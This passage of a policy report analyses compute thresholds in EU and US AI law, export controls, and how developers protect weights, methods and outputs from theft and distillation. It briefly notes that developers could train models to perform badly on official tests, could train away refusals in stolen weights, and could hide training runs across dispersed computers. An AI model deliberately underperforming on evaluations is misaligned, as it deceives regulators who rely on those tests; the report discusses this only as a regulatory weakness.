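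Later updates could easily push V4-Pro over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pre-training run as further development of the same model. Epoch AI's estimate of V3.2's training compute is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP higher than V3's pre-training compute. An equal addition would bring V4-Pro to 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek's post-training method may add less compute to the count than it used, because the Commission's exclusion for teacher models seems to cover the training of the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4. The computation that the specialists and V4-Pro performed during distillation would still count.

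The estimate's margin of error is also larger than its 3 per cent gap from the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, so a provider could report 9.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵. The rule of six operations leaves out some computation that would raise the total. V4-Pro is therefore quite likely to be above the threshold by the Commission's method, but only DeepSeek has the records needed to check.

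The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can treat similarly capable models differently. CAISI found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 is far above the European threshold but below the American one of 10²⁶ FLOP. V4-Pro is also below the American threshold, but it is so close to the European one that whether it crosses depends on how its training compute is counted.

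Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably doesn't reach the American threshold either. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the European threshold after pre-training on 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than V3 used. It would cross the American one only after 160 trillion, almost five times as many as V4-Pro used. K3 could take over a simulated company network, but unless Moonshot did an extraordinary amount of reinforcement learning, it falls outside both states' definitions of a frontier model.

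### Other ways thresholds fail

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a stricter policy, an international ban on training above a set amount of compute. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. As training gets more efficient, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and he regards algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

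Training across scattered computers makes it easier for a developer to hide a training run that exceeds the compute threshold, because no single site looks large enough to attract attention. The total number of operations doesn't fall, so a developer that reports honestly still exceeds the threshold. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for suspicious data traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

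A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computation on each answer. This computation does not count towards the legal thresholds. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of it might still require large clusters that governments could monitor.

Distillation is another way to stay under the EU's compute threshold. A company could train a teacher model with 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it private, and publish a student model trained with 9 × 10²⁴. If the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, generating a set of answers as large as R1's would take about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, adding only about 0.01% to the student's total. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic risk because of its abilities.

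The rules are looser still for developers who modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's indicative test, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. When they can't know or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That equals the compute used for V3's entire pre-training, and removing the safeguards from an open-weight model would take far less.

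These failures would do more damage to Barnett's ban than to the existing laws. A single dangerous model trained in secret could defeat the purpose of a ban, whereas a reporting law can still produce useful information about the models it covers.

### Updating the threshold

The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware. But the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has the original 10²⁵. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after that, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

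Lowering the compute threshold would catch cheaper models, but also many harmless ones. At sixfold progress, the EU would have needed a threshold of 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP by August 2026. At V3's cost per operation, a training run of that size costs about $450,000, less than the $510,000 testing programme described earlier. Small models trained on enormous amounts of text can cross a low threshold without being especially capable. Two of the eight small models in the Commission's examples exceeded 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, though they had only 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

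Raising the compute threshold exempts these developers but also more followers. The European Commission estimated in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP cost tens of millions of euros. At V3's cost per operation, that much compute costs about $16 million. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude V4-Pro, even with a generous allowance for post-training compute.

### Testing capabilities directly

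A capability test would treat V4-Pro and GPT-5 the same if they performed equally well, regardless of what their developers spent. The EU already has a version of this, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

But the Commission can test a model only after it has been trained. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, the Commission can't recall them by designating the model months later. Testing also costs money, and Barnett warns that it is hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could train its model to do badly on the official tests.

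Compute works better as a first filter. Regulators could set a fairly low compute threshold that triggers a few cheap automated tests, and require expensive testing by human experts only for models that score high on them. This would have covered V4-Pro without making every small developer hire a red team. It would still miss specialised biological models, which can be dangerous at around 10²⁰ FLOP and need separate rules.

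### Regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development. A company whose spending passed a threshold would have duties covering all its relevant work, including models it uses only internally. It couldn't avoid those duties by splitting its training into smaller runs or publishing a distilled model.

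Suppose the threshold were $1 billion a year. The figures below are only a rough guide, because they mix R&D compute with spending on AI infrastructure, which also serves customers.

| Company and period | Spending | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion on R&D compute | Yes |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million on R&D compute | No |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million on R&D compute | No |
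| DeepSeek, 2025 | About $180 million on infrastructure | No |
| DeepSeek, January to July 2026 | About $1.6 billion on infrastructure | Probably |

A spending test would therefore have covered DeepSeek in 2026, while California's revenue test probably would not have. But DeepSeek had already released V3 and R1 by then. Z.ai, which later published a model able to build complete exploits, was far below the spending threshold. A $100 million threshold would include all four companies, along with many that do nothing dangerous.

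Regulators would also need to see companies' accounts. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out research on its own hardware, and outsiders' estimates of DeepSeek's chips differ widely. A company could move research to an affiliate or record it as the cost of serving customers. Tax authorities face similar problems and can demand records, but a European or American regulator would have little power to inspect a company in China that only publishes weights online.

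Spending identifies the companies most likely to develop dangerous new capabilities first, but it does little to identify followers that reproduce those capabilities cheaply. Company-based rules would therefore have to be combined with some test of the models themselves.

### Chip export controls

Export controls limit the supply of compute. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. After DeepSeek released V3 and R1, some people concluded that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had come close to the frontier despite them.

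V3 is weak evidence for that conclusion. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the original rules, mainly by slowing the connections between chips, and the United States didn't ban its sale to China until 2023. Nvidia says DeepSeek bought its H800s lawfully, which suggests it bought them before the ban. If so, V3 shows that the original rules left a useful chip on sale, but it is little evidence of how well a strict ban works. US officials claim that DeepSeek also obtained banned H100s. If true, that would point to poor enforcement, which is a separate problem.

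DeepSeek's chief executive, who blamed chip bans for the company's difficulties, has an interest in persuading people that the bans should end. But DeepSeek's work to cope with slow connections between chips supports his claim, because a developer with plenty of fast chips would have had less reason to do that work.

The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how long the controls delay a developer. If they leave it with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have, the delay is about 15 months when algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, nine months at sixfold and six months at sixteenfold. Access to chips still matters when algorithms improve faster, but restricting it causes a shorter delay.

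Export controls are also better at preventing large training runs than small ones. V3's pre-training needed 2,048 chips for 54 days. At the same speed per chip, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 37,000 chips for three months. Smugglers can supply a few thousand chips more easily than tens of thousands. And if algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, about 340 chips could then train a model that matches V3 in 54 days. The controls are therefore a poor way to keep an existing capability from spreading, though they may slow a Chinese company that wants to overtake the leaders.

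Restrictions on chips have little effect on people who only want to use a model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once Moonshot published K3's weights, restrictions on China's access to chips could not stop people in other countries from using the model.

The controls reduce American chip companies' sales and encourage Chinese developers to buy from domestic suppliers. DeepSeek's planned data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips may be partly a result. If those chips become good enough, the United States will lose much of its influence over Chinese training and some of its ability to estimate how much training is taking place.

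Barnett also worries about this loss of information. He wants governments to keep chip production in a few places, restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and require new chips to report their location. He would also have small buyers rent computing from large data centres instead of owning chips. These measures would help regulators check a developer's claims about compute, but would give a few governments and cloud companies a lot of control over who can train a model.

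## What developers need to protect

Chip controls limit what a rival can buy, but the rival can get by with fewer chips if it takes what another developer has made. A frontier developer has three assets worth taking: its model weights, its training methods, and the outputs it sells to users. Cheap training changes the value of each differently.

### Weights and the five security levels

Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model, not data, researchers or a training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

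| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular updates, ordinary cloud data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
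| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except when serving users, eight layers |

The layers matter because their effects multiply. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is 9 per cent, through four 0.8 per cent and through eight less than 0.01 per cent. But none of them helps if there is a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

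The limits on outgoing data rely on the large size of the weights. Kimi K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 21 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Under a limit of one megabyte a second, copying it would take 18 days. Serving users requires much less data. The sixteen-chip system that one user set up for K3 produced 147 tokens a second, or roughly 600 bytes, so 1,700 such systems could serve users within the same limit. But the experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

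They also disagreed about the top levels in general. Some believed SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of requirements for AI data centres intended to reach that level.

### Whether weights are still worth stealing

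Cheap training gives companies alternatives to stealing a model. A company that can accept older performance levels can train its own model, for about $16 million if it can repeat V4-Pro's pre-training, or download one for free. RAND leaves published weights out of its recommendations because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can get another.

Unpublished weights also lose value as other developers catch up. A thief who took Claude Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026 could have used them to build exploits about five months before the open-weight GLM-5.3 offered the same ability. Stealing them in August would have given the thief only a month's lead.

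The newest weights are still worth stealing, because nobody can close that five-month gap by spending more. The thief also saves the cost of catching up, though this is much less than the leader's total research spending. The spending data that Denain and Wu collected for MiniMax and Z.ai suggests that the saving is roughly $100 million to $200 million a year in computing.

An intelligence agency may care less about the money than about using a frontier model for hacking without filters or a provider's logs. Cheap post-training makes stolen weights more useful to the agency, which can train away refusals or add skills. Stolen weights are also better for distillation than an API, because the thief can see all the token probabilities. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, so one could copy each new model as it appeared.

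Cheap training therefore reduces the reward for stealing older models much more than for stealing the newest one. A leading developer needs its best security from the moment a model is trained until a comparable one is publicly available.

### Training methods

Training methods are more valuable when they save more compute. If a technique cuts the compute needed for a given performance tenfold, a developer that has it can do with 2,048 chips what would otherwise take 20,480. At the $32,000 per chip implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek, that saves about $590 million in hardware. If export controls leave a company with a quarter of the chips it wants, a technique that cuts compute fourfold could make up the whole shortfall.

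Large numbers of chips are hard to hide, but a technique can fit in a short document or an employee's memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), warns that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The report's experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally say too much at conferences. Knowing what doesn't work is also valuable, and a list of ten failed ideas that cost $20 million to test would fit on one page.

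A stolen method is less useful than stolen weights to someone with few resources, because weights work immediately and a method requires chips, data and engineers. With a tenfold saving, $10,000 buys as much training as $100,000 did before, which is still far too little to train a model like V4-Pro. For a company with $100 million to spend on compute, the same saving is like having another $900 million, and it helps with every later model too. A small group could still sell the method to such a company.

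Methods also go out of date. According to the catch-up formula, ordinary progress would match a tenfold saving in 1.3 years at a sixfold annual rate, or in ten months at a sixteenfold rate. Someone else may find the same technique before then.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to illustrate how good algorithms can offset a shortage of chips. But DeepSeek has published many of its methods, and a thief has no reason to steal those. The papers do leave out some of what the engineers learned.

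Leading developers most need to protect the methods that put them ahead of what low-cost developers have published. Theft of a method helps only the thief, whereas publication helps both leaders and followers.

Protecting methods is hard on employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for methods, to match those for model weights. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting disks and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third bans personal devices from AI research and adds software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff. At the fourth, employees have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and do without AI coding assistants that run on outside systems. The fifth includes living quarters on site.

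Such rules could slow the research they protect, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams. Suppose the fourth level reduced a developer's algorithmic progress from sixfold to fivefold a year. After one year, the developer would be about five weeks behind where it would have been without the rules. That delay is worth accepting if it prevents a theft that would have brought a rival six months closer, but not if DeepSeek was about to publish the same idea.

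### Outputs

A developer can keep its model's weights secret, but it has to show customers the model's outputs to earn money. Cheap post-training makes those outputs more useful to a rival, which can train its own base model on them.

One defence is to limit how many requests a customer can make with the same login details, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. A programmer who uses an AI agent every day could easily make that many requests, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block many paying customers.

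Developers can also look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are copying its outputs, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the copiers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 21,600 copiers and almost 100,000 honest customers. If the service suspended everyone flagged, more than four in five suspended customers would be innocent. Having staff check each case first would prevent many of these wrongful suspensions, but it takes time and money.

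Even very good detection may not be enough. If Anthropic had blocked 95 per cent of the 24,000 accounts before they sent anything, the remaining 1,200 could still have collected about 800,000 exchanges at the same rate per account, which is about the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set. Requests that a rival passes on from its own customers are even harder to recognise, because real users wrote them.

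Identity checks make new accounts harder to create, but they put off people who value their privacy and exclude some who lack the right documents. A developer can also withhold token probabilities, or show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. This gives someone trying to copy the model less to learn from, but it also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer. RAND's experts agreed that the effectiveness of many AI-specific defences was very uncertain.

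### What has changed since 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that OpenAI vetted staff more strictly, introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection. Under a practice called "information tenting", employees could work on or discuss a project only if they had clearance for it.

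DeepSeek seems to have sped up these changes rather than started them. OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek released R1 in January, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI had already used tenting for o1, which came out before R1. The new fingerprint scanners and offline computers protect weights and methods, but OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which uses outputs that customers can buy.

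Developers later made further security commitments, but these are hard to link to cheap training. Google DeepMind's safety framework used to recommend RAND's SL2 for models with dangerous misuse capabilities. In April 2026 the company raised this to "Security Level 2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new standard adds background checks, an insider-threat team and round-the-clock incident response, which bring it closer to SL3. OpenAI has promised its international partners hardware-backed security and defences against insiders, but these promises are too general to compare easily with RAND's levels.

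By August 2026 developers also had to protect themselves from their own models, for reasons unrelated to the cost of training. OpenAI halted some internal work on a new model because of the cyber threat it might pose, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### Why a rival's security matters

Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's precautions are worth much less to society if others don't take them too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise says that some of its measures will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

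Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and thieves have a 20 per cent chance of stealing from one and a 50 per cent chance of stealing from the other. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 60 per cent. If the more careful developer cuts its risk to 2 per cent, that chance falls only to 51 per cent. If both reach 2 per cent, it falls to 4 per cent. Thieves who can choose will also go for the easier target, and if the less careful developer publishes its weights, they can simply download them.

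Cheap training makes theft more likely by adding developers. If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 40 per cent. But in the months when only one company has a new capability, thieves have no weaker target. Defenders are trying to prepare during that time, so the leader's security is still valuable to the public even if its rivals are careless.

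Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company use weaker security than recommended if that security is at least as strong as what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. The company could therefore cite a low-cost rival with poor security to justify weaker protection of its own. It could also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

### What a small budget can pay for

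Almost any developer can reach SL1. RAND notes that companies get many protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and advises those at this level to rely on existing products instead of inventing their own. For R&D, MiniMax rents all its computing and Z.ai appears to rent most, so both can benefit from their providers' guards and security staff. But they may have little control over the hardware, which becomes a problem at SL4, where the data centre itself may need a different design.

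RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. In an invented example, a basic security programme needs ten people at $200,000 a year each, or $2 million a year in total, and a much stronger one costs $50 million a year.

| Comparison | Basic programme ($2 million) | Stronger programme ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | 36% | about 9 times the cost |
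| MiniMax's yearly R&D compute | 1.4% | 35% |
| Z.ai's yearly R&D compute | 0.9% | 23% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 | 0.04% | 1% |

A company the size of MiniMax could easily afford the basic programme, but the stronger one would take much of the money it needs to compete. Open-weight developers avoid much of this expense because they only have to guard each model's weights until they publish them. For K3, that was eleven days after release.

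A low-cost developer that finds its model too dangerous to publish has to protect the weights from criminals, and perhaps from states, with security it built for a model it meant to give away. DeepSeek's $22 billion could pay for excellent security, but money alone can't provide it quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks must begin well before a company needs them, and that the strictest facilities can take years to complete.
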